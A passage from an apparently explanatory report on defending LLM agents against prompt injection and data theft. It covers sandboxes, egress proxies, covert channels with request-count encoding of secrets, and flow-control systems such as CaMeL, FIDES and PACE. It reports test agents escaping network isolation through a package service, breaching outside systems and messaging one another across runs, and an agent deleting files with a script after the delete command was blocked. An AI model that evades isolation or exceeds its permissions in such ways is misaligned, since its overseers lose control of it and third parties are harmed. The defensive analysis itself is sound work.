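To decrypt traffic, the proxy receives the program's encrypted connection itself and opens a second one to the destination. Programs accept this arrangement only if the owner installs the proxy's certificate in the sandbox. The proxy then handles passwords and documents in readable form, which makes it a more valuable target for attackers.

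A proxy that does not decrypt traffic must rely on the host name the program supplies. Anthropic warns that a program may use *domain fronting*, in which it gives the proxy the name of a permitted host but addresses the encrypted request to another site behind the same provider. Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt traffic by default. An experimental setting makes it decrypt traffic to insert credentials, but adds no content filtering.

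*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) points out that content filters look for forbidden text or known secrets. A message that encodes a key in its spacing contains neither, so it passes. Decrypting traffic is therefore more dependable for enforcing exact rules on methods, paths and accounts than for judging whether a text is safe.

### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

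OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at high risk of attack, such as executives and security teams. It became available to organizations in February and to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so no live browsing request leaves OpenAI's network. The announcement says the mode also "deterministically disables" some other tools and capabilities.

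Lockdown Mode considerably reduces what ChatGPT can do. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, the setting disables deep research and agent mode. ChatGPT also can't download files for analysis and may not show images in ordinary replies. Search results may be stale or missing. Users can still upload files, and they can turn the mode off for a single chat.

In the blog post *OpenAI Help*, Willison (2026) welcomes the design because it blocks the route by which data could leave, one part of what he calls the lethal trifecta, without relying on a model that an attacker might subvert. He infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined data thief. That seems fair, since OpenAI says it disables some features entirely for lack of strong deterministic guarantees.

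OpenAI does not claim that the mode prevents every leak. It says risk remains from apps that stay enabled, unforeseen combinations of features, and new techniques. Planted text in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong.

Apps are the largest exception for a company like Ana's. In company-managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable apps, and administrators choose which actions to permit. OpenAI advises against permitting any action in an untrusted app, and against permitting write actions in a trusted app if an attacker might see the result. Under this guidance, a tool that can email any address is high risk, while one that can email only Ana's trusted colleagues is medium risk.

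### Domain and method settings in Codex

Lockdown Mode does not affect Codex, which has its own network controls. When Codex runs in the cloud, the owner can leave it offline or allow access to a list of domains. Another setting limits requests to the read-only HTTP methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. An offline agent can't read current documentation or install a package it turns out to need.

On a developer's own computer, two separate settings determine what commands can reach:

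| Network access | Network proxy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Off (default) | On or off | No connections |
| On | Off (default) | Unrestricted connections |
| On | On | Connections that the rules permit |

The middle row is an easy mistake to make, because even a careful list restricts nothing if the developer forgets to enable the proxy. Codex's web search is a separate tool and by default uses an index that OpenAI prepares in advance. OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

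OpenAI lists prompt injection, theft of code or secrets, and malware among the risks of turning on network access. If an attacker may control DNS lookups, it recommends also enforcing limits at a lower network layer.

### File and network limits in Claude Code

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When a user turns it on, the list of permitted domains starts empty, and Claude Code normally prompts the user for approval the first time a command needs a new domain. Administrators can configure the proxy to block unlisted domains without prompting.

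Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Fewer prompts should mean fewer careless approvals, but the figure doesn't measure protection against attacks, and it comes from the company that built the sandbox.

Anthropic argues that restricting an agent's network access also requires restricting its file access. A compromised agent that can read secret keys may send them out if the network is open. An agent that can write anywhere may alter a startup or settings file and gain network access later. Claude Code therefore blocks sandboxed commands from writing to many such files, even in folders where they can otherwise write.

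The sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's web-fetching tool follows separate permission rules, while local MCP servers run with the user's full access. To restrict these too, the owner has to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program.

Two default behaviours also weaken the boundary. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may try to run it outside, subject to the user's permission settings. The owner can turn off both.

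Plain `ssh`, most database drivers and `ping` can't connect from inside the sandbox, and Docker is incompatible with it. Users can exempt such programs, but an exempted command runs without file or network limits.

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* now warns that any approach permitting network egress can still leak data the agent can read. The sandbox documentation specifically mentions broad domains such as `github.com`. The claim in *Beyond permission prompts* that sandboxing leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated" was therefore too strong.

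### A permitted domain is not a trusted recipient

Many services accept uploads from anyone with an account. Codex's preset list of common dependencies has about 70 domains, including `github.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`. These sites supply useful software and documents, but they also host files for millions of unrelated customers.

Suppose Ana's company permits `github.com` so that scripts can fetch a charting library. An attacker plants a script that uploads the pending contracts to the attacker's GitHub account, using the attacker's token. The proxy allows the connection because `github.com` is on the list, and the list doesn't restrict which GitHub accounts can receive files. Narrowing Ana's tokens doesn't help because the script doesn't use them for the upload.

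The remedy is to make the rule describe the permitted use rather than only the host. For the charting library, it could look like this:

```json
{
  "host": "github.com",
  "methods": ["GET"],
  "paths": ["/corp/charts/"],
  "account": "corp-reader"
}
```

Each field removes a different possibility:

| Rule | What a planted script can still do at GitHub |
|---|---|
| Host only | Upload to any account and read any public file |
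| Host and method | Read any public file, or private files with a supplied token |
| Host, method and path | Read files under the permitted path |
| Host, method, path and account | Read only those files that `corp-reader` can open |

The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to enforce the last three rows. It also has to normalise the path before comparing it, as with file names in tool arguments. A GET rule relies on the service not changing anything in response to a GET request. Even then, the request can carry data in its URL, so it still matters who receives it.

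Restricting HTTP methods isn't enough when a task requires uploads. For Git, Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code uses a proxy that checks the repository, confirms that the agent is pushing only to the configured branch, and then adds the real credential. A planted script could still put stolen text in the permitted branch, where anyone with access to the branch could read it.

Such rules take more work than a list of domains because each service identifies accounts and objects in its own way, and the owner may have to update the rules when a service changes. A company can probably manage this for an agent with a few fixed tasks, but a general coding agent that needs dozens of sites will be much harder to restrict.

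### Lampson's confinement problem

Even exact rules leave some ways to pass information. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program leaking that data to the program's owner. He noted that a leak generally leaves no sign, unlike a badly done job, which leaves evidence in the program's output.

Lampson divided the possible leaks into three kinds:

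| Channel | Lampson's example | A version for Ana's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The program writes a file that its owner reads later | A script saves a contract in a folder the attacker can open |
| Legitimate | The program encodes data in the customer's bill | The assistant encodes data in a permitted web request |
| Covert | The program varies its load on the computer, and another program measures it | A script varies the time between permitted requests |

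A covert channel is one that nobody intended for communication. Its signal may be weak and noisy, but Lampson observed that, with a suitable encoding, any nonzero effect can carry data.

Lampson's simplest solution is total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. He called this rule "quite impractical", since even an ordinary request to the operating system can leak information. A second rule lets the confined program call other programs, but each of them must be either trustworthy or confined too.

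For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed *masking*, in which the customer determines everything the confined program puts into them. If enforcing this adds too much overhead, the customer can accept some leakage and limit how much data the channels can carry.

### How many requests a secret needs

Suppose the proxy lets the assistant check prices by fetching any of 64 pages on the supplier's website. It decrypts the traffic, permits only GET requests and refuses any URL that doesn't exactly match one of the 64. An attacker who can read the website's logs can still learn something from which page the assistant requests.

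A choice among M equally usable pages carries log₂ M bits. For 64 pages that is 6 bits, since 2⁶ = 64. If the secret has K bits, the number of requests is:

`n = ⌈K / log₂ M⌉`

Each request carries six bits, so leaking a 160-bit key takes ⌈160 / 6⌉ = 27 requests. The attacker and the planted script only need to share a mapping, set in advance, from pages to six-bit values. Every request goes to a permitted page and contains no part of the key, so a content filter finds nothing.

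The same formula shows how much the size of the secret matters. A contract of 20,000 characters, at eight bits each, has 160,000 bits:

| Permitted pages | Bits per request | Requests for the key | Requests for the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 160 | 160,000 |
| 64 | 6 | 27 | 26,667 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 16 | 16,000 |
| 65,536 | 16 | 10 | 10,000 |

Limiting the number of requests therefore protects long documents quite well, but keys much less. If the assistant can make five requests per task, the choice and order of those requests can carry about 30 bits, so sending the key out takes six tasks. These figures do not give the channel's full capacity, because compression would shorten the contract and the timing of requests would carry additional bits.

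Cached content removes this channel, provided that none of the assistant's requests reach an outsider. For example, company software could fetch all 64 pages every night in a fixed order and let the assistant read the copies. The supplier's logs would then look the same whatever the assistant read. This is masking in Lampson's sense, because trusted software determines the requests. The drawback is that the prices the assistant reads may be a day old.

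The cache must not fetch a missing page when the assistant asks for it, or refresh pages according to what the assistant reads. A service called a cache may still do either. OpenAI's August 2026 report on a security incident describes WebCache, a research service that could give test runs controlled access to internet content. In May, agents used it to reach the internet and create a repository at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. A cache that allows such activity does not provide the isolation this argument requires.

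### Isolation failures in 2026

The largest reported failures of network isolation this year occurred in tests of how well models can attack computer systems. Companies ran these tests without the usual safeguards. An office assistant is unlikely to attack systems unprompted, but an attacker who compromises it may be as persistent as the tested models.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. Test machines that should have been offline had internet access, although the models were told in their prompt that they had none. Models then gained access to three organizations' real systems. In the most serious case, they extracted credentials and reached several hundred rows of a production database. In another, a model published a harmful software package that 15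 real systems ran.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents in six of them. The two organizations it had reached by the time of its statement had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic says that checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The direct probes in *Permission Denied* do this kind of advance check. Trying to connect to one outside address before the tests began might have exposed the error.

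OpenAI's environment restricted network access but let agents use an internal service that supplied software packages. In July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and reached the public internet. They then compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, where they obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

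OpenAI's outbound controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through the package service. Under Lampson's rule about called programs, that service needed to be either confined or trustworthy under attack, because the agents could call it and it had a route to the internet. The same applies to any egress proxy, since a flaw in the proxy can undo every rule it enforces.

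From May, agents in separate runs also used the package service to leave messages for one another. At first they did this without exploiting any flaw, because OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the service. Blocking connections between the agents would not have stopped this as long as they could all write to the service.

Monitoring had produced warnings before the intrusion. An alert on 27 June led staff to the unusual activity, but they decided the test did not need to stop. After the service failed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the flaws it had found. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet through a different flaw the next day.

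## Rules on data passing between permitted tools

Suppose Ana asks the assistant to email Ben a summary of the third-quarter report and to email the supplier to confirm a delivery date. The company's rules therefore let it read the finance folder and email both Ben and the supplier. Together, these permissions let the assistant follow a planted instruction to paste a rival firm's pending contract from the folder into its email to the supplier, which neither read access nor email access would allow alone. The monitor accepts the file because it is in the folder, and the recipient because Ana named the supplier.

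*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern on Android phones. An app that can read Gmail credentials passes them to another app that can use the internet, and neither exceeds its own permissions. To prevent this kind of theft, a rule has to track data from one tool to the next.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

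Two well-known rules of thumb concern which capabilities an agent has at the same time. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that three capabilities together can let an attacker steal a user's data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses a similar list and gives the example of an assistant that reads strangers' emails, searches the user's inbox and sends replies.

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
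|---|---|---|
| Input | Exposure to untrusted content | [A] Processing untrustworthy inputs |
| Access | Access to private data | [B] Access to sensitive systems or private data |
| Action | Communicating externally in a way that could be used to steal data | [C] Changing state or communicating externally |

Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) quotes a rule that agents "must satisfy no more than two" of three properties within a session. The rule applies until research makes it possible to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* says that an agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as human approval.

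The trifecta doesn't cover harm other than data theft. If the assistant can delete files but can't send anything outside the company, it lacks the third capability, but a planted instruction could still make it delete everything in the finance folder. Meta's version covers this case because deleting a file changes state.

The Rule of Two can allow an agent that reads public comments and posts replies on the company's website, even though a planted comment could make it announce a false product recall. The agent has properties A and C but no private data, and Meta's diagram labels any two properties "Safe". The company could count its website as a sensitive system, but then almost any useful tool that writes something would give an agent property B as well as C.

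Counting properties within each session can also miss attacks that cross sessions. On Monday, a session without access to private data might read the supplier's document and save notes from it in a shared folder. On Tuesday, a session with access to private data and email might read only company files, including those notes. Neither session has all three properties, but the planted instruction can reach the second one through the notes.

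Both rules are also too coarse for Ana's first job. The assistant has all three capabilities when it emails Ben, even though Ben is allowed to read the report. Because the rules depend only on how many of these capabilities the agent has, they apply equally to a message to Ben and one that sends a contract to the supplier.

### Labels that follow the data

*Information-flow control* labels each piece of data and carries the label over to anything derived from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two-part labels that record who may read the data and whether it came from a trusted source.

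When two pieces of data are combined, the result takes the stricter value of each part. Only people who may read both can read the result, and it is trusted only if both sources are. With R for the set of readers, t for trust, and untrusted ranking below trusted:

`(R_1, t_1) ⊔ (R_2, t_2) = (R_1 ∩ R_2, min(t_1, t_2))`

In Ana's case, the labels could be:

| Data | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
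| Pending contract | Ana, Ben | Yes |
| Supplier's document | Ana, Ben, the supplier | No |
| Model input containing both | Ana, Ben | No |

The confidentiality rule on `send_email` permits a message only if every recipient is allowed to see all the data the model had read when it wrote the message. Once the assistant has opened both files, the software blocks an email to the supplier but permits one to Ben. The rule applies even if the email doesn't quote the contract.

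This rule does not prevent an injection. The planted paragraph can still make the assistant send Ben a false summary or the text of the contract, which he is allowed to read. Costa and colleagues therefore describe a second rule, which permits a consequential call only if no untrusted data influenced it. That rule would also block the email to Ben.

### How labels block useful work

The software can't see which parts of its input a model used. Unless it has some other evidence, it must assume that every output depends on everything the model has read. Over a session, the label can therefore only become stricter:

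| The assistant has just read | People it may still email | Is its input trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Anyone | Yes |
| The supplier's document | Ana, Ben, the supplier | No |
| A pending contract | Ana, Ben | No |
| A budget note that only Ana and Carla may read | Ana | No |

After the agent reads the last file, the confidentiality rule blocks the summary for Ben even if nothing in it came from the budget note. The trust rule would have blocked every email after the first file. When Costa and colleagues enforced label rules on an ordinary agent, the share of AgentDojo's Slack tasks it completed when no attack was present fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

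*GIF* (2026) tries to reduce this *over-tainting* by measuring how strongly each part of the input affects the model's output. If the measured effect is zero, the output need not inherit that part's label. The method measures local sensitivity, which is how the output responds to small changes around the actual input, and its guarantee applies only near that input. Another approach keeps restricted data out of the planning model's input, so that its label never changes.

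### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) divides the work between two models, an idea Willison proposed in 2023. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a *privileged* model plans the task and a *quarantined* model processes untrusted content. Ana's first job would go like this:

1. The privileged model receives Ana's request but no file contents. It writes the plan as a short program:

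```python
files = search_files("third-quarter report")
text = read_file(files[0])
summary = ask_reader("Summarize the main results", text)
send_email("ben@corp.example", "Third-quarter results", summary)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value came from.
3. At the third line, the quarantined model reads the file and returns a summary. It has no tools, so it can't act on an instruction in the file.
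4. Before the interpreter sends the email, a policy function checks the arguments and their origins, then allows or refuses the call and gives a reason.

At step 4, the function has this information:

| Argument | Origin | What a policy could require |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Ana's request | The address came from Ana or the company directory |
| Subject | The plan | Nothing further |
| Body | The report, through the quarantined model | The recipient may read the report |

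The planted paragraph can still change the summary, but it cannot add a call that reads a contract, because the plan was complete before the system opened any file. The plan also uses the first file in the search results, so a supplier might get its own document summarized instead by giving it a suitable title.

Suppose Ana asks the assistant to send the summary to whoever reviewed the report. The plan can have the quarantined model extract an address from the file, but the policy may refuse the call because the recipient came from the file. A rule that checks only the text of the address could not detect where it came from.

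Debenedetti and colleagues, who developed CaMeL, reported that it solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found a much larger drop on the banking tasks, where CaMeL completed only 37.5% with its policies on, about half its rate with them off. However, some attacks succeeded when the policies were off.

### What CaMeL's successors change

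When a plan fails, CaMeL can retry. The error may contain text from a file, so CaMeL censors such errors before the next attempt. *The LLMbda Calculus* argues that this gives no formal guarantee, because each retry starts without labels even though it depends on what happened before. The paper defines a formal language for agents and proves that its interpreter follows the definition. On the banking tasks, its system Randori completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies on, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs.

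*CaMeLoT* addresses the limits of policies that check one call at a time. Such a policy can't express the requirement that Ben eventually receives his summary, and a monitor that can only stop actions can't enforce it. Because CaMeL's plan is a program, software can analyse it before it runs, and *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, to support this analysis. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even the restricted Python in CaMeL's plans is hard to analyse this way, and recommends a simpler language built for security.

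*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) deals with agents that delegate work. If the assistant puts text from the supplier's document into its instructions to the chart maker, the chart maker's planning model treats it as a trusted request. The paper's system, Multi-CaMeL, passes such values separately from the instructions and keeps their labels, so the chart maker can apply the same rules. The paper's evaluation used a trivial policy, so it does not show how well stricter policies work across agents.

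### Hiding only untrusted data: FIDES

FIDES, a system from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets a model choose each tool call as it goes. When a tool returns data that would tighten the label on the model's input, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still read any trusted fields in the same result.

The planning model asks a quarantined model to summarize the report text held in one variable, and the summary goes into a second variable. The planning model then proposes an email to Ben with the second variable as the body, and the software inserts the text. FIDES can permit the call because only trusted data influenced the choice of tool and recipient, even though the body is untrusted.

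Sometimes the next step depends on what a file contains. For example, Ana may want Ben to receive the summary only if the report is final. The quarantined model can return a yes or no, which FIDES reveals to the planner. An attacker may be able to change the answer but can't fit an instruction into one bit, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted file while refusing free text. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed it.

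The tests used GPT-4o and produced these completion rates without an attack:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, label rules | FIDES, label rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data let the agent complete many of the tasks that labels had blocked. The exception was travel, where the rules already permitted most calls and the model struggled with variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many banking failures were by design, because those tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, and the rules then forbid a payment.

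No attack broke FIDES's label rules, while 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent without them. AgentDojo's scoring still counted three successes against FIDES. The researchers discounted such cases after inspecting them, partly because some attacks changed only the text of a message or did something the policy allowed. Ben's summary could therefore still be inaccurate even if no attack broke the rules.

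Costa and colleagues also marked as untrusted every field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks targets, but a real owner would not know the targets in advance. If Ana's company forgot to mark suppliers' documents as untrusted, FIDES would show the planted paragraph to the planning model.

### Checking paths and effects: PACE

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, leave the agent's planning unchanged and check each call just before it runs. The planning model can read planted text, as Ana's assistant does. PACE combines two checks:

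1. The path check records how data moved between earlier calls. If protected or untrusted data could reach an unsafe effect through the new call, it looks for the cheapest way to break the path, such as blocking the call.
2. The effect check compares what the call would do with the authority that software derives from the user's authenticated request. It covers the operation, target and arguments, as well as limits such as a budget and an expiry time.

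In Ana's case, the path check may detect text from the contract in the message to the supplier. It looks for protected values and a fixed set of their encodings, so it can miss a paraphrase, a translation or a secret split into fragments. FIDES would keep the contract's label on a paraphrase, because it applies a source's label to everything derived from that source and doesn't compare the text.

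Li and colleagues prove their guarantees for a *certified* version, which keeps every break that the path check requires. Their experiments used a different version, which can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check accepts it. The proof that the path stays broken may then no longer apply.

The experiments covered eight benchmarks and three models. Among 79 comparisons of attack success, PACE had the lowest rate in 62 and tied for lowest in 14. The results for AgentDojo show the worst group of attacks for each model:

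| Model | Attack success: undefended | CaMeL | PACE | Tasks completed: undefended | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 62.6% | 35.1% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% | 28.1% | 5.1% | 75.7% | 60.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100.0% | 36.1% | 8.1% | 73.8% | 57.0% | 72.1% |

The figures for other systems need caution because Li and colleagues ran those systems themselves. On WASP, a benchmark for web agents, attacks succeeded more often against their run of FIDES than against the undefended agent with all three models. A defence that hides data and refuses calls should not make attacks easier, so the result may be due to how they adapted FIDES to the benchmark.

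| | FIDES | PACE |
|---|---|---|
| What the planning model reads | Trusted data and variable names, unless it opens a variable | Everything, including planted text |
| How the system follows data | Labels pass to everything derived from it | Recorded links and matching values |
| AgentDojo attacks | None broke the rules | Up to 8.1% succeeded, depending on the model |
| AgentDojo tasks completed | About 50%, against 84% undefended (averages of the four groups) | At most 3 percentage points below undefended |

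FIDES gives a stronger guarantee about where data goes, while PACE interferes less with the agent's work. Their scores come from different models and attacks, so the scores don't establish which is safer.

Li and colleagues also tested the two checks separately on 1,167 cases with the Qwen model. On the AgentDojo cases, the agent completed 76.8% of its tasks with no defence, 64.6% with the effect check alone, and only 13.6% with the path check alone. Either check alone reduced attack success on those cases from 37.4% to zero, so following data added no measurable security, probably because the attacks needed calls that the user had not authorized. But Ana did authorize an email to the supplier, so checking the recipient can't replace a rule on what the email contains.

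An adaptive search made the undefended agent carry out 21 of 30 unauthorized actions, but none against PACE. With only 30 targets, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11.4%. The search did not test attacks that stay within the user's authority.

### Filtering data before the model sees it

If the price in a contract never reaches the model, no later rule has to track it. Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda apply this idea in Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), where a proxy between the agent and its tools checks each request and filters the response before the model reads it.

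Two policies control the proxy. The *owner policy*, from the party responsible for the data, sets the most that any agent may do. The *agent policy* can only narrow this for one agent. For the assistant's file searches, they could combine like this:

| | Owner policy | Agent policy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Finance folder | Files from this quarter | Finance files from this quarter |
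| Maximum results | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Fields | Title, text, author | Title, text, price | Title, text |

The agent policy lists the price, but the owner policy withholds it, so the assistant does not receive it. Misconfiguring the assistant therefore can't give it more than the owner allowed, although the owner may have allowed too much. If T(S) is the set of exchanges that the owner policy S permits, and T(S, A) is the set permitted when the agent policy A also applies, then `T(S, A) ⊆ T(S)`.

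The proxy can refuse each call, hold it for a decision outside the agent, or permit it. It can narrow a permitted request before sending it. When the response arrives, the proxy removes forbidden records, then removes forbidden fields, then masks sensitive values in what remains. It can remove a named field exactly, but it finds secrets in free text by matching patterns, which can miss some.

### The 3,621 trials of OBPE

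Millstone and colleagues ran 71 tasks under 17 combinations of model and protection, three times each. The tasks used simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems that companies use to track work. The main comparison used four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, with six data-handling rules in the prompt. The table shows the observed rates with and without OBPE:

| Outcome | Prompt rules only | Prompt rules and OBPE |
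|---|---|---|
| Any recorded security failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| An exact protected value appeared in the answer | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| A forbidden change took effect | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful completion | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The first row counts a trial if any of the three events below it occurred. Because some scenarios had more tasks than others, the researchers also compared matched trials, weighting each scenario equally. In that comparison, OBPE reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 27.7 to 54.9. The zero for protected data largely reflects the proxy's design, which keeps that data from the model.

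Adding the prompt rules reduced exact disclosures in answers from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still reached the model about as often. When a second model reviewed Sonnet's answers, security failures still occurred in 58.6% of trials, because the reviewer acted only after the tools had returned data or made changes.

Task fulfilment fell partly because the policy was meant to stop some tasks. None of the ten tasks that OBPE should refuse, or the two it should hold, counted as fulfilled. The fulfilment rate was 71.7% on the 54 tasks where it should change a request or response. Only five tasks were meant to pass unchanged, too few to estimate how often OBPE would obstruct ordinary work.

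*Safe and useful completion* requires that the agent finish the permitted work without a recorded failure and without revealing a protected fact through paraphrase. A language model judged whether the work was done and whether a paraphrase revealed a protected fact. This measure rose with OBPE because much of the work agents completed without it was unsafe. With scenarios weighted equally, the gain was 21.8 points, or 19.1 according to a second judge. The judges agreed about disclosure in 94.5% of trials but about whether the work was done in only 87.2%, so these figures are less certain than the recorded failures.

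A fault in the simulated services affected 116 trials in the main comparison. Excluding them changed the estimated reduction in failures only from 41.2 to 40.5 points.

### Values that agents worked out from filtered data

In four of the 1,065 trials with full OBPE, the answer contained an exact protected email address that the model had never received. OBPE had correctly removed the address, but the agent guessed it from the person's name, which was still visible, and the usual format of addresses at that domain.

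In another trial, the agent filtered records by a hidden email field and reported how many matched. Two addresses contained `@partner`, one contained `yara` and one contained `singh`. The proxy masked the addresses in each response, but the service used the real values to select the rows. An agent could recover an address by running a series of such filters. The automatic record of failures did not include this leak because no exact address appeared.

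Forbidding filters on hidden fields would stop these questions but also break legitimate policies, such as one that shows a manager only their own team's records. Millstone and colleagues suggest distinguishing filters that the policy sets from those that the agent chooses. Other options are to round the counts, require a minimum number of matches or limit the number of related questions. They tested none of these.

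### Noninterference

*Noninterference* is the requirement that a secret make no difference to what an observer sees. If c is everything in a run except the secret, and s_0 and s_1 are any two values the secret could have, then:

`view(c, s_0) = view(c, s_1)`

This must hold for every c and every pair of values. An agent's behaviour can vary at random, so Li and colleagues give a version that compares the probability of each possible view. They use it as a standard and do not claim that PACE meets it.

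Removing a field shows only that the field is missing from one response. The row counts show why this is weaker. Suppose an agent asks how many hidden addresses contain `yara`, and the company has one customer:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden address | `yara.singh@partner.example` | `tom.lee@partner.example` |
| Address field in the response | Removed | Removed |
| Number of matching rows | 1 | 0 |

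The two runs differ only in the secret, but the agent sees different counts. Noninterference would require that nothing visible depend on the address, including the order of results, error messages and timing.

FIDES also does not guarantee noninterference. It enforces *explicit secrecy*, which covers data that goes directly into a call but not what the choice of calls reveals. If the assistant emails the supplier only when a hidden contract is worth over a million euros, the supplier learns something about the contract just by receiving an email. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after a call to a tool that may read secrets. PACE has a similar gap, since an observer may learn something from seeing it refuse a call.

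*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) also argues that noninterference is too strong for useful agents. An assistant that sends its user's availability to anyone who requests a meeting violates noninterference by design. Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is *relatively secure* if an injection reveals nothing that the reference agent couldn't also reveal.

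An attacker gains nothing new by planting an instruction that makes the meeting assistant send its user's calendar, because a genuine meeting request would have produced the same calendar. The agent fails the test if the instruction also makes it send a password reset code, because no meeting request would make the reference agent send one.

Dongol proves that a monitor can achieve relative security by withdrawing every tool that injected text could trigger, no later than the first read of untrusted data, and never restoring those tools. Withdrawing them later leaves time for a harmful call. The proof assumes that the plan is fixed beforehand and that each injection causes a single call, and it doesn't cover what an attacker learns from timing.

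If the monitor treats the files as untrusted, Ana's email to Ben can't be sent, which is also the drawback of Schneider's rule against sending after a file read. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent has the same monitor and can't send the summary either. The company therefore has to test separately whether Ana's work gets done.

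## When the permitted tools are themselves dangerous

Suppose the company also has Ana's assistant repair the script that compiles the quarterly report, publish the price page on the company's website, correct customers' addresses in a database and pay suppliers' invoices. The developer adds four tools for these jobs: `run_command`, `deploy`, `run_sql` and `pay`. The earlier controls still work, but a compromised assistant can now erase the customer database or empty the bank account using only calls the policy permits.

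### Why a true bound may give little assurance

The argument has three steps:

1. A deterministic control limits harm to W, the harm from the worst sequence of calls it permits.
2. Some jobs need a tool whose worst use is severe, and the control can't refuse that use without also refusing the job.
3. For those jobs W is large, so the bound alone gives the owner little assurance.

The second step is the one to question. Write `b ~ g` when a harmful call b and a good call g look the same to every check they pass through. A deterministic rule must then allow both or refuse both. If J is the set of calls the job needs, any controls that permit the whole job satisfy:

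`W ≥ max harm(b), over every b where b ~ g for some g in J`

An owner can reduce the harm from a dangerous permitted tool in three ways. A narrower tool, or a rule that uses more information, lets through fewer harmful calls that look like good ones. A spending cap or an undo period limits the damage from the harmful calls that remain. If neither is enough, the owner can withhold the tool and give up the job it was meant to do.

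The table shows how far the first two ways go for five tools:

| Tool and job | Worst use if the policy checks only the tool's name | Worst use after narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| `run_command`: repair the report script | Delete or alter anything the account can reach | The same, within whatever environment the company confines it to |
| `deploy`: publish the price page | Replace the whole website | False prices on one page until someone restores the old version |
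| `run_sql`: correct a customer's address | Erase the database | False addresses, up to a daily limit |
| `pay`: pay suppliers' invoices | Empty the account | False invoices from registered suppliers, up to a cap |
| `send_email`: send Ben a summary | Send any readable file to anyone | False figures for Ben |

The argument is right about these tools as developers usually supply them, but only the shell is hard to narrow. The other four are dangerous mostly because they are more general than the job requires.

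### Tools that can do almost anything

An allowlist that includes a shell or a programming language excludes very little, because either can do the work of most other tools. Many users grant this access without noticing. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own allow-rule for shell commands by June. Anthropic counts 5% who allow every command and another 43% with rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allows nearly as much because it permits any Python program.

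A list of forbidden commands doesn't help much. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, the course provider Alexey Grigorev recalls a post about a coding agent whose owner had blocked the usual command for deleting files. The agent wrote a Python script to delete them instead. The story is second-hand but unsurprising, since the block covered only one of many ways to delete files.

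The remedy is to replace the general tool with one that does only the job. The assistant got `run_code` to draw charts, so a `draw_chart(kind, labels, values)` tool could take its place. For the customer database, the developer can write the command in advance and let the assistant supply only the values:

```python
def update_address(customer_id, address):
    db.execute(
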